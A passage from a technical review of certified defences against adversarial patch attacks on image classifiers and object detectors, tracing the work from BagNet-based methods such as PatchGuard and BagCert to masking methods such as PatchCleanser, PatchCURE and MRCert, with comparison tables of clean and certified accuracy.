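| Madala and colleagues, 128-pixel patches | All three beyond 128 pixels | 74.7% | 78.4% | 3.7 |
| Chen and colleagues, 32-pixel patches, linear probe | All three beyond 32 pixels, and labels for learning features | 62% | 73.2% | 11 |
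| Thiry and colleagues, one hidden layer | Deep features | 39.4% | 55.1% (BagNet-17) | 15.7 |
| *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, five images per class | Position information | 61.4% | 64.2% | 2.8 |
| *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, linear probe | Position information | 74.9% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| *Transformer in Transformer* | Position information | 80.5% | 81.5% | 1.0 |
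| *SeqPE* | Position information | 78.8% | 80.4–81.2% | 1.6–2.4 |
| Chou and colleagues | Position information | 72.9% | 76.6–77.7% | 3.7–4.8 |

Removing position information lowers accuracy less in every case than limiting a network to patches of about 33 pixels. The 78.8% in *SeqPE* is also higher than the 76.1% of the ResNet-50 with which BagNet was first compared. A network can therefore match that ResNet-50 without being given any patch's position, if it can combine patches from across the image.

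Wider patches steadily reduce the accuracy loss, but not through range alone, since the network can also use order and interaction within each patch. No model in the table removes interaction while keeping range and order. The transformer results suggest that most of BagNet-33's nine-point deficit comes from short range and the lack of interaction between distant parts, and less of it from the loss of order. This inference assumes that the transformer results apply to convolutional networks, and it would not hold if the transformers had recovered much of the patch order from the patches' edges.

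## Certified defences against adversarial patches built on small receptive fields (2020–2021)

In 2020, several research groups used BagNet's small receptive fields to defend against adversarial patches. If each feature depends on only a small part of the image, an attacker who alters a small area can change only a few features. A defender can then sometimes prove that the unchanged features will outweigh the altered ones.

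### The threat model

An adversarial patch models a physical attack, such as putting a printed sticker on a stop sign. The attacker fully controls the sticker but can't change the rest of the camera's view. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) cites an attack that reduced ImageNet accuracy to 0% with a square 42 pixels wide on images 299 pixels wide, about 2% of the area.

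The usual threat model lets the attacker place one square patch anywhere in the image, even over the main object, and set its pixels to any values. The attacker knows the defence and all of the network's weights, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. The defender knows only the patch's maximum size.

Early defences tried to detect suspicious pixels or smooth them out, but they failed against attackers who knew how they worked. Levine and Feizi report that one such attack reduced the ImageNet accuracy of the best of these defences to 14%. A certified defence tries to prove, for each image, that no patch of a given size can change the prediction. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. Clean accuracy is its accuracy when there is no attack. The first certified defence against adversarial patches tracked the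 range of values that each layer of a network could produce, which was too slow for ImageNet.

### How many features an adversarial patch reaches

Consider one dimension first. The adversarial patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive fields are $r$ pixels wide, and neighbouring fields start $s$ pixels apart. A field overlaps the adversarial patch if its left edge lies at one of $p + r - 1$ positions, from $r-1$ pixels to the left of the adversarial patch up to its last pixel. Fields start only every $s$ pixels, so the number that overlap is at most

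$$w = \left\lceil \frac{p + r - 1}{s} \right\rceil$$

In two dimensions, the adversarial patch reaches at most $w \times w$ features. Xiang and colleagues use this formula in their defence, PatchGuard. The table applies it to an adversarial patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of a 224-pixel image. BagNet's stride is 8.

| Network | $p + r - 1$ | $w$ | Features reached | Share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
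| BagNet-9 | 40 | 5 | 25 of 729 | 3.4% |
| BagNet-17 | 48 | 6 | 36 of 676 | 5.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 64 | 8 | 64 of 576 | 11.1% |

ResNet-50's receptive field is 483 pixels wide, so a single adversarial patch can reach all 49 of its features. The patch affects distant features less, but when Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of each image, the network misclassified 99.9% of the images. The share of features whose own top class was wrong rose from 59.9% to 84.4%.

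### Why averaging is still unsafe

A small receptive field limits how many features an attacker can change, but not how much each one can change. Suppose BagNet-17 gives a photograph an average score of 3 for "bicycle" and 1.5 for "unicycle". Over 676 patches, the lead for "bicycle" adds up to 1,014. An attacker who controls 36 of those patches can overturn it by shifting the difference by a little over 28 in each, and averaging does not limit the size of the shift. Xiang and colleagues found that successful attacks on ResNet-50 produced extremely large local logits for the wrong class.

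They also tested BagNet-17 on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes, with negative scores set to zero but no other protection. Clean accuracy was 95.5%, but certified accuracy was 0%. A certified defence therefore also needs to combine the scores so that a few extreme values can't decide the result.

### Clipped BagNet: limiting each score

The simplest solution is to limit how large any score can be. Zhanyuan Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 with Clipped BagNet. As Xiang and colleagues describe it, the defence replaces each local logit $u$ with

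$$\tanh(0.05\,u - 1)$$

which always lies between −1 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes −0.76, 20 becomes 0, 40 becomes 0.76, and 1,000 is still no more than 1.

Let $k$ be the number of patches that the attacker can reach, and let $\delta$ be the predicted class's lead over the runner-up among all the others. In the worst case, every reached patch gives the predicted class −1 and the runner-up +1, which reduces the lead by 2. The final lead is then at least $\delta - 2k$, so the prediction is safe if

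$$\delta > 2k$$

For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel adversarial patch, $k$ is 36, so the other 640 patches must provide a lead of more than 72, an average of about 0.11 each.

Clipping also weakens genuine evidence. Raising a logit from 20 to 40 adds 0.76 to the clipped score, but raising it from 40 to 60 adds only 0.20. Clipped BagNet's clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 49.5%, compared with 56.5% for undefended BagNet-17 in the same study, probably because BagNet depends on high scores from some of its patches.

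### De-randomised smoothing: voting on crops

Levine and Feizi applied the same idea to ordinary networks. They show the network one small part of the image at a time, instead of building a small receptive field into it, and replace all other pixels with a special "null" value. The visible part is either a square block or a column as tall as the image. The network classifies the image from every possible block or column, and the class with the most votes wins. Each vote counts for at most 1, so the votes need no clipping.

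For ImageNet, they used columns 25 pixels wide on images 299 pixels wide. Columns that run off the right edge continue on the left, so there are 299 of them. Each column votes for every class to which a ResNet-50 gives a probability above 0.2, so it can vote for several classes or none. A 42-pixel adversarial patch touches 42 + 25 − 1 = 66 columns, about 22% of the total. The attacker can take 66 votes from the winner and give 66 to a rival, so a lead of 132 votes is enough for a certificate, or 133 if the rival would win a tie.

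The name comes from an earlier method, randomised smoothing, which showed the network scattered pixels chosen at random. There are about $4 \times 10^{73}$ ways to choose 45 pixels from a 784-pixel image, so that method has to estimate the vote from a sample. Levine and Feizi's system can count every vote, because there are only 299 columns.

An adversarial patch is also less likely to overlap a block of adjacent pixels than the same number of scattered pixels. On an 8-by-8 image with a 3-by-3 patch, four scattered pixels include at least one corrupted pixel 46% of the time, compared with 25% for a 2-by-2 block. On CIFAR-10, with patches 5 pixels wide, the scattered-pixel method certified at most 13.3% of images. The column method certified 50.4% when the researchers estimated the vote from random samples and 58.1% when they counted every vote.

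Unlike a BagNet patch, a column spans the full height of the image, so the network can use vertical order and interaction. Each column also covers 8% of the image, compared with 0.6% for a BagNet-17 patch. Even so, the system's clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 44.6%. One likely reason, as with Madala and colleagues' patches, is that training penalises each column's errors separately.

Columns also offer little protection against wide, flat adversarial patches. With the 4-pixel columns that worked best on CIFAR-10, a 5-by-5 patch touches 8 of the 32 columns. A patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high covers about the same area but touches 27. A certificate would then need a lead of 54 votes, but a class can get at most 32. Metzen and Yatsura (2021) found in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* that certified accuracy falls close to zero for such shapes.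 Blocks don't have this weakness, but there are far more of them to classify. Certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images took 788 seconds with blocks and 28 with columns.

### PatchGuard: removing the most suspicious window

De-randomised smoothing counts how many votes the attacker can change but ignores where they are. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the cost with a row of eleven votes, where C is correct and W is wrong:

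C C W C C W C C W C C

The correct class leads by 8 votes to 3. If the attacker can change three votes, the rule above requires a lead of at least 6, but the lead is only 5. However, the three votes must be neighbours, and any three neighbours here include one that is already wrong. The worst result is therefore 6 to 5, and the correct class still wins.

PatchGuard uses the fact that the corrupted features lie together. Its algorithm has four steps:

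1. Set all negative local logits to zero.
2. For each class, slide a window of $w$ by $w$ positions over the grid and find the place with the most evidence for that class.
3. Remove the evidence in that window and add up the rest.
4. Predict the class with the highest remaining total.

If the attacker adds a lot of false evidence for "toaster", the corrupted window will have the most evidence for that class, and PatchGuard will remove it. A small amount may escape removal but won't change the result.

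To make this precise, let $t$ be a wrong class's evidence outside the corrupted window, $e$ the evidence that the attacker puts inside it, and $e'$ the evidence in the window that PatchGuard removes. The remaining total is $t + e - e'$. The algorithm has an optional threshold, $T$, and removes a window only if it holds more than that share of the class's evidence. There are four cases:

| What PatchGuard removes | Consequence | Remaining total |
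|---|---|---|
| Exactly the corrupted window | $e' = e$ | $t$ |
| A window elsewhere | $e' \geq e$, or it would have chosen the corrupted one | at most $t$ |
| A window that partly overlaps the corrupted one | $e' \geq e$, for the same reason | at most $t$ |
| Nothing | $e/(t+e) \leq T$ | at most $t/(1-T)$ |

With $T = 0$, the setting that certified the most images, an attack can leave a wrong class with at most $t$, the evidence that class already had outside the corrupted window.

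The correct class can lose evidence twice, first when the attacker reduces its scores in the corrupted window to zero, and again when PatchGuard removes the window with the most remaining evidence for that class. PatchGuard certifies an image only if the correct class's remaining score exceeds the upper limit on every wrong class's score, wherever the attacker puts the adversarial patch.

Here is a small example with eight positions in a row and windows two positions wide:

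| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 22 |
| Unicycle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Suppose the attacker corrupts positions 1 and 2, erases the evidence for "bicycle" there, and writes in a score of 30 for "unicycle" at each. Simple addition would give "unicycle" 64 and "bicycle" 14. PatchGuard removes positions 1 and 2 for "unicycle", which leaves 4. For "bicycle" it removes positions 7 and 8, which leaves 6, so the prediction is still correct. The certificate repeats the calculation for every window the attacker could choose:

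| Corrupted positions | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 | 5–6 | 6–7 | 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest total for "bicycle" | 6 | 10 | 11 | 8 | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Highest total for "unicycle" | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

"Bicycle" wins in every column, so the image is certified without anyone having to simulate an attack.

Xiang and colleagues also trained BagNet for another 20 epochs after ordinary training, while masking the 6-by-6 window with the most evidence for the correct class. This trains the network to use evidence from several parts of the image. The extra training raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 13.3% to 26.0% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

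### BagCert: training for the certificate

Metzen and Yatsura's defence, BagCert, also uses a network with a small receptive field, but it scores every class as either 0 or 1 at each position. These scores resemble the yes-or-no votes that Brendel and Bethge tried with BagNet-33, except that BagCert applies the threshold that produces them during training as well as afterwards.

For the correct class $y$ and a rival $c$, let $\Delta_{i,c}$ be the vote for $y$ at position $i$ minus the vote for $c$. It is 1, 0 or −1. If the adversarial patch is at location $l$, it can reach a set of positions $R(l)$, and in the worst case $\Delta$ becomes −1 at all of them. The correct class wins despite this if its lead elsewhere is greater than the number of reached positions. Metzen and Yatsura call this Condition 3.2:

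$$\min_{c \neq y} \sum_{i \notin R(l)} \Delta_{i,c} > |R(l)| \quad \text{for every location } l$$

Condition 3.3 is simpler. It compares the lead over the whole image with twice the largest number of positions that the attacker can reach, $R^{\max}$:

$$\min_{c \neq y} \sum_{i} \Delta_{i,c} > 2R^{\max}$$

This is essentially Levine and Feizi's rule. It assumes that attackers remove a full lead at every position they reach, even where the correct class had no lead.

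Metzen and Yatsura show the difference between Conditions 3.2 and 3.3 with a one-dimensional example in which the adversarial patch can reach three positions. The correct class leads by 5 overall. Condition 3.3 requires a lead of more than 2 × 3 = 6, so it doesn't certify the image. But the three reachable positions contribute only 1 to the lead, and the others contribute 4. If the attacker turns all three against the correct class, that class still leads by 4 − 3 = 1, so Condition 3.2 certifies the image.

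Checking every location takes little computation because the program stores running totals of the votes from one corner of the grid and can compute the sum over any rectangle from four of those totals.

Training with votes of 0 or 1 presents a difficulty, because small changes to the weights usually don't change any votes. Metzen and Yatsura therefore compute the votes with a hard threshold but adjust the weights as if it were a smooth curve. They minimise

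$$\mathcal{L} = -\min\Big(\min_{c \neq y} \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_{i,c},\; M\Big), \qquad M = \frac{2R}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of positions and $R$ is the largest number of reached positions that training should prepare for. This is called a margin loss. It rewards a larger lead over the strongest rival until the lead reaches the margin $M$, after which a further increase brings no benefit. Metzen and Yatsura derive it from Condition 3.3 by assuming that every number of reached positions up to $R$ is equally likely.

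Their ImageNet model has a 17-pixel receptive field, a stride of 4 and a 56-by-56 grid. By the formula for $w$, a 32-pixel adversarial patch affects 12 × 12 = 144 of the 3,136 positions, so Condition 3.3 requires a lead of more than 288 votes. With $M = 0.25$, the training target is a lead of 784, which is enough to cover larger adversarial patches too. The ImageNet model also needed a second loss term that favours a clear winner, because without it training tended to settle on nearly the same scores at every position.

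With the same trained network, Condition 3.3 certified 18.9% of ImageNet images and Condition 3.2 certified 22.9%. On CIFAR-10, BagCert reached 86% clean accuracy and 60% certified accuracy against 5-by-5 adversarial patches, and took 43 seconds to certify the test set.

### Results on ImageNet

The table shows top-1 accuracy for adversarial patches of three sizes. All figures except BagCert's come from Xiang and colleagues, who also applied PatchGuard's masking to Levine and Feizi's column classifier. Clean accuracy is for defences set up for 2% patches.

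| Defence | Clean | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard with BagNet-17 | 54.6% | 32.3% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| BagCert | – | – | 22.9% | – |
| PatchGuard with columns | 43.6% | 19.7% | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| De-randomised smoothing | 44.4% | 17.7% | 14.0% | 11.2% |
| Clipped BagNet | 49.5% | 13.4% | 7.1% | 3.1% |

Masking reduces clean accuracy by only two points, comparing PatchGuard with an undefended BagNet-17. The small receptive field causes a larger loss, since an ordinary ResNet-50 gets 76.1%.

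PatchGuard's lead comes at least as much from training as from masking. With ordinary training, its certified accuracy is 13.3%, nearly twice Clipped BagNet's but slightly below that of de-randomised smoothing. On the column classifier, where the special training wasn't practical, masking added only 1.7 points. Clipped BagNet might also have improved with training designed for its own certificate.

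Metzen and Yatsura wrote that BagCert beat all earlier defences on ImageNet, but they compared it with the May 2020 version of PatchGuard. The later version reached 26.0%, about three points higher than BagCert. Both results are far below the 62.1% that *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) gives for PatchCleanser, which masks parts of the image itself and then uses an ordinary network.

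Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and the true accuracy under attack may be much higher. The proofs assume that the attacker can set every score whose receptive field overlaps the patch to its worst value. When Metzen and Yatsura attacked BagCert on CIFAR-10, they could usually flip the votes in the middle of the affected area but found it much harder near the edge, where the patch covers only a sliver of each receptive field.

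PatchGuard scores higher when it is allowed five guesses. Against a 2% adversarial patch, its top-5 accuracy is 76.6% clean and 52.9% certified, so for many images the attacker can push the correct class out of first place but not out of the top five. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) measures how many guesses each image needs to guarantee that the correct class is included. For PatchGuard with a vision transformer and 16-pixel adversarial patches, the average was 199 of the 1,000 classes, compared with 333 without masking. Images that PatchGuard can't certify with a few guesses evidently tend to need hundreds, which makes the certificate nearly uninformative for them.

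### The best patch size for a defence

A wider receptive field makes the network more accurate but lets an adversarial patch reach more of its features. Xiang and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNette with PatchGuard:

| Network | Clean, 2% | Certified, 1% | Certified, 2% | Certified, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | 96.3% | 88.9% | 86.0% | 82.1% |
| BagNet-17 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 83.0% |
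| BagNet-9 | 91.8% | 85.5% | 82.8% | 79.8% |

BagNet-17 certifies the most images at every patch size, though its advantage over BagNet-33 is small. BagNet-9 has the fewest corrupted features, but its clean accuracy is lower. Its gap between clean and certified accuracy at 2% is also slightly larger than BagNet-17's (9.0 points versus 8.3), probably because its evidence is weaker and its top class leads by less.

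The best BagNet to use depends on the size of the adversarial patch. On CIFAR-10, when the patch covers 6.2% of the image, BagNet-9 has a certified accuracy of 37.5%, compared with 26.8% for BagNet-17 and 20.6% for BagNet-33. Clean accuracy, however, rises with receptive field size, from 75.0% for BagNet-9 to 87.9% for BagNet-33.

### How much evidence BagNet can spare

PatchGuard works only if the network can do without part of its evidence. To check this, Xiang and colleagues removed a window from BagNet-17's feature grid at every possible position, for every image in the ImageNette validation set:

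| Size of the removed window | None | 2×2 | 4×4 | 6×6 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 95.8% | 95.7% |
| Images with at least one wrong answer | 4.1% | 5.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% | 8.5% |

Even with the least favourable 6-by-6 window removed, BagNet-17 classifies 92.7% of images correctly. This fits Brendel and Bethge's finding that BagNet adds up evidence from many patches and seldom relies on a single one. PatchGuard's certified accuracy is lower because the correct class must still score highest after losing two windows, one to the attacker and one to the defence.

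Evidence against classes also contributes little to accuracy. Setting negative scores to zero lowered BagNet-17's accuracy on ImageNette from 95.9% to 95.5%. Limiting positive scores lowered accuracy more, especially with small patches. When Xiang and colleagues also capped scores at 5, BagNet-33 fell from 97.2% to 94.1%, BagNet-17 to 87.9% and BagNet-9 from 92.5% to 73.8%, while ResNet-50 lost less than a percentage point. Few of a small-patch network's local predictions are correct, so those few need high scores to outweigh the others.

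On tasks harder than ImageNette, BagNet's correct predictions have smaller margins. On full ImageNet, PatchGuard certifies fewer than half of the images it classifies correctly. In many of the correctly classified images, the correct class scores only slightly higher than other classes, which are presumably often closely related to it.

### Larger adversarial patches, other shapes and running time

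*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls PatchGuard's guarantees "brittle" because they offer no protection if the adversarial patch is even slightly larger than the defender assumed. Some corrupted features may then lie outside the removed window, and their scores have no upper limit. In defences that use votes or clipped scores, a larger adversarial patch only changes a few more bounded scores.

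Defenders can reduce this risk by assuming a larger patch than they expect, with little loss in certified accuracy. On ImageNette, PatchGuard certified 89.0% of images against a 1% adversarial patch when its window matched the patch size, and 86.0% when the window was large enough for a 4.5% patch. It still certified 50.7% against a square 96 pixels wide, which can hide the entire object in some photographs.

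The shape of an adversarial patch affects PatchGuard much less than it affects column smoothing. For adversarial patches of roughly 2,200 pixels on ImageNet, PatchGuard's certified accuracy was 14.2% for a square and between 11.7% and 15.3% for rectangles, including some nine times as long as they were wide. However, the defender must know the shape in advance. Several separate adversarial patches are also a problem, because a single window may not cover them all. Defences based on clipped scores or votes handle them more easily, since their certificates require only the number of features the attacker can reach.

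PatchGuard's masking adds only 4.5 milliseconds per image to BagNet-17's running time, for a total of 16.6. When PatchGuard uses a classifier that sees columns of the image instead of BagNet-17, the total is 404.4 milliseconds. BagCert certified the 50,000 ImageNet validation images in about seven minutes, or 8 milliseconds each, though on different hardware.

### DetectorGuard: finding hidden objects

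In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) extended the approach to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene. They wanted to stop attackers from hiding objects, such as a pedestrian in the path of a self-driving car. A robust detector built from BagNet alone would miss too many objects even without an attack, so they used BagNet to check an ordinary detector.

BagNet-33 maps where it finds evidence of any object. The system sets negative scores to zero, so an attacker trying to hide an object can at most erase the evidence in the features that the adversarial patch reaches. The system then compares the map with the ordinary detector's boxes. It raises an alert if a cluster of evidence has no box, but it accepts a box that has no evidence, so objects that BagNet misses don't reduce ordinary performance.

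The table shows results for the YOLOv4 detector with adversarial patches 32 pixels wide. Average precision summarises detection quality without an attack. The other columns give, for different patch positions, the share of objects for which the system provably detects part of the object or raises an alert.

| Dataset | Average precision, before → after | Far from the object | Close to it | On top of it |
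|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 92.9% → 92.4% | 24.6% | 18.6% | 7.5% |
| MS COCO | 73.6% → 73.4% | 10.1% | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 93.1% → 92.4% | 30.6% | 10.9% | 2.1% |

The check lowers average precision by less than one point, but most objects still have no guarantee, partly because many are small. On MS COCO, more than 44% of objects are smaller than the adversarial patch, which can cover them completely. The guarantees are strongest when the adversarial patch is far from the object, because BagNet's features near the object then stay intact. An ordinary detector, by contrast, can miss an object even when the adversarial patch is in a distant corner of the image.

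An alert also doesn't recover the correct detections. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a self-driving car could respond to one by handing control back to the driver. With YOLOv4 on PASCAL VOC, the system raised false alerts on 4.0% of unaltered images when the detector was set to find 80% of objects.

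## Why patch defences moved to whole-image models (2021–2026)

A defence can't certify an image that its model gets wrong even without an attack, so certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. PatchGuard with BagNet-17 had a clean accuracy of 54.6% on ImageNet, while ordinary networks had reached 80% or more by 2021. Certifying those networks required a method that works even when a single adversarial patch can affect every feature.

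### PatchCleanser: masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) applies its defence to the input image instead of the features. It covers part of the image with a blank mask, runs an ordinary classifier on the masked copy, and repeats this with masks in other places. When a mask hides the whole adversarial patch, the classifier's input contains none of the attacker's pixels.

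The defender doesn't know where the adversarial patch is, so the masks together have to cover every possible location. If the adversarial patch is $p$ pixels wide and the mask moves $s$ pixels at a time, the mask's width $m$ must satisfy

$$m \geq p + s - 1$$

For a 32-pixel adversarial patch on a 224-pixel image, six mask positions in each direction require steps of 33 pixels and masks 64 pixels wide. That gives 36 masks, each hiding about 8% of the image.

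One round of masking isn't enough to recover the right answer. At least one masked copy is free of the adversarial patch, but the attacker may control the answers for all the others, and the defender can't tell which is which. PatchCleanser therefore uses a second round:

1. Classify the image under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each answer that differs from the majority, leave its mask in place, and add every mask in turn as a second one.
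3. If the answer stays the same under every second mask, return it. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

Suppose a photograph of a bicycle carries a "toaster" sticker, and there are four masks, of which only mask 3 hides the sticker. Masks 1 and 2 give "toaster", mask 3 gives "bicycle" and mask 4 gives "unicycle". The second round tests the two minority answers:

| First mask | Answer | Adding mask 1 | Adding mask 2 | Adding mask 3 | Adding mask 4 | Result |
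|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Bicycle | Return "bicycle" |
| 4 | Unicycle | Unicycle | Toaster | Bicycle | Unicycle | Discard |

PatchCleanser certifies a clean test image if the classifier gives the right label under every pair of masks, including each mask paired with itself. A wrong minority label then fails the second round of masking, because one of the second masks hides the adversarial patch and restores the right label. If the majority label is wrong, the right label is in the minority. It passes the second round because its first mask already hides the patch, and this happens before PatchCleanser falls back on the majority label. With 36 masks, the check covers 666 pairs.

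With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy against adversarial patches covering 2% of the image. Its certified accuracy was higher than PatchGuard's clean accuracy. Clean accuracy sets the upper limit on certified accuracy, but PatchCleanser's higher limit explains only part of the gain. It also certified 74% of the images it classified correctly, compared with 48% for PatchGuard.

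Some images cannot be certified because two masks can hide the object completely. In other cases the object is still recognisable but the classifier fails, and better training can help. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, trained on the masks that caused the largest errors instead of random ones. In their tests, this raised a transformer's certified accuracy against 2% patches from 61.2% to 63.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.2% to 82.0%.

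### Smoothed vision transformers: a better classifier for strips

*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, also from 2021, kept Levine and Feizi's vote over columns of the image but replaced the ResNet with a vision transformer. The vote uses 224 columns, each 19 pixels wide. A 32-pixel adversarial patch touches at most 50 of them, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 100 votes for the prediction to be certified.

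Transformers suit this task because, unlike a ResNet, they can leave out blank patches. For a 19-pixel column, the transformer processes 28 or 42 patches instead of 196.

Replacing ResNet-50 with a transformer of similar size raised clean accuracy from 51.5% to 63.5% and certified accuracy from 18.3% to 31.6%. A larger transformer reached 69.3% and 38.3%. Widening the columns to 37 pixels at test time raised the larger model's clean accuracy to 73.2% and left its certified accuracy almost unchanged at 38.2%, even though the required lead rose to more than 136 votes. The wider columns evidently made the votes reliable enough to offset the larger required lead.

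These figures are still far below PatchCleanser's, probably because each vote uses so little of the image. Even a 37-pixel column leaves out more than 80% of the image, whereas two PatchCleanser masks hide at most about 16%.

### PatchCURE: local layers first, global layers later

Both methods run a network many times per image. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured speeds on one graphics card. An undefended transformer processed 192 images per second, PatchCleanser processed about 2, and the most robust version of the column vote processed 0.8. PatchGuard processed 177 because it needs only one pass through BagNet.

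PatchCURE combines the two approaches by splitting a network into early and later layers. The early layers have a small receptive field, so an adversarial patch can corrupt only some of their features. PatchCURE then applies PatchCleanser's double masking to the grid of features instead of the image. The early layers therefore run once, and only the later layers, which can combine features from the whole grid, run again for each mask.

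In the transformer version, the early layers allow self-attention only within small groups of patches. A group can be a block of two by two patches (32 by 32 pixels) or a strip across the full image, either 16 or 32 pixels wide. The table shows results for 32-pixel strips as the split moves through the transformer's 12 attention layers, with certified accuracy given for 2% adversarial patches.

| Local layers | Global layers | Clean | Certified | Images per second |
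|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 78.3% | 44.2% | 189.9 |
| 11 | 1 | 79.1% | 45.9% | 109.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 80.0% | 46.7% | 58.4 |
| 6 | 6 | 81.8% | 47.5% | 34.4 |
| 3 | 9 | 82.1% | 47.8% | 23.9 |
| 0 | 12 | 82.2% | 47.8% | 19.7 |

With no global attention layers, the later part of the model consists only of averaging and a linear classifier. Repeating it for every mask takes very little computation, so the defence is nearly as fast as the undefended transformer. Making one attention layer global cuts the speed by over 40% and adds 1.7 points of certified accuracy. Making the last few layers global adds almost no accuracy.

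The shape of the groups matters more for certified accuracy. With all 12 layers global, the version based on 32-pixel blocks certifies 61.6% of images, compared with 47.8% for the strip version. The two versions then have the same early layers, so the strip version probably does worse because its masks hide full strips of the image, while the block version's masks are compact. With all layers global, the block version is essentially PatchCleanser and equally slow, at 2.0 images per second.

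### CertMask and the current record

PatchCleanser remained the standard for several years. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal still called it the state of the art in *PatchDEMUX* (2025), and extended it to photographs with several labels by certifying a separate yes-or-no answer for each class. On MS COCO, their system achieved 85.3% average precision without an attack and 44.9% certified average precision.

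*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest published figure for recovering the right label. Against 2% adversarial patches on ImageNet, it reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% "robust" accuracy, which it defines the same way as certified accuracy. It gives 82.4% and 64.9% for the strongest transformer-based rival, PatchCleanser with the training method of Saha and colleagues. Saha and colleagues' own main results are slightly lower than these.

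CertMask uses only one round of masking. It places the masks so that exactly $k$ of them hide each possible adversarial patch, with $k$ set to 6 in the main tests. If the model predicts the same class for every masked copy of the image, CertMask returns that class. If the predictions differ and one class has exactly $k$ votes, it returns that class. Otherwise, it returns the majority class.

The paper's theorems prove that the masks cover every location often enough, but not that this voting rule withstands every attack. By the paper's formula, the 2% test needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. Suppose a sticker on the bicycle photograph changes the answer to "toaster" in all 1,170 copies where any of it is visible. "Bicycle" then has exactly six votes and wins. But if one of those 1,170 copies still gives "bicycle", it has seven votes, no class has exactly six, and the majority answer is "toaster".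 An attacker may not need to plan this, since a mask that hides nearly all of the sticker will often leave the right answer intact.

The 75.5% has therefore not been shown to be a certified accuracy in the same sense as PatchCleanser's 62.1%. It is closer to what other systems achieve when they only have to detect an attack, which needs just one round of masks. The best results with a proof of recovery for 2% adversarial patches are between 61% and 65%, depending on the training and on who ran the test.

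### Certified detection is a different guarantee

A certified recovery system guarantees the right label under attack, while a certified detection system guarantees only that it will raise an alert if an adversarial patch causes a wrong label. The usual detection rule is to raise an alert if the model labels any masked copy of the image differently from the full image. If the model labels every masked copy of a clean image correctly, a successful attack must trigger the alert, because the copy whose mask hides the adversarial patch still gets the right label while the full image gets a wrong one.

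*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extends this rule to images for which the model mislabels some masked copies. Its system, HiCert, certifies such an image if the model has low confidence in all of these wrong labels. HiCert raises an alert when a masked copy's label differs from the full image's, and also when the labels match but the model has low confidence in the masked copy's label. An attacker who exploits one of the wrong labels therefore triggers an alert in either case.

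With a confidence threshold of 0.8, HiCert certified 82.0% of ImageNet images against 2% adversarial patches, almost all of the 82.5% that its classifier got right. The older rule certified 69.3% with the same classifier. But HiCert also raised false alerts on 48.6% of the clean images the classifier got right, compared with 16.0% for the older rule. Setting the threshold to its maximum would certify every image by raising an alert every time. A certified detection rate is therefore informative only alongside the false alert rate, and HiCert's 82.0% is not an improvement on PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

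### MRCert: certifying images that may already be under attack

Researchers measure certified accuracy on test images they know to be clean, but in deployment nobody knows whether an image already contains an adversarial patch. If a patch has changed the classifier's answer, the check used by PatchCleanser and PatchCURE fails, because the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label and the predictions under different masks no longer agree.

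*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by applying up to four masks at a time. If some pair of masks changes the answer, the system looks for a single mask after which no two further masks change it. That suggests the first mask has removed the adversarial patch. Certifying such an image also means allowing for a second patch, so the answer must stay the same under three further masks.

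The extra masks reduce the number of clean images that the system can certify:

| Adversarial patch | System | Clean | Certified | Certified even after an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6% | 63.5% | – |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4% | 53.4% | – |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |

The last column shows the share of clean images for which MRCert guarantees both the right label and a certificate after any single attack. In a test with real 16-pixel attacks on 500 images, MRCert certified 35.1% of the images on which the attack had fooled the undefended classifier, while PatchCURE certified none.

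MRCert still uses a small receptive field because Zhou and colleagues built it on PatchCURE's transformer with local early layers. BagNet was not a usable alternative because the BagNet version of PatchCURE could not certify any image against two adversarial patches of any size. Certifying against two patches requires the same robustness to four masks.

### What small patches still cost

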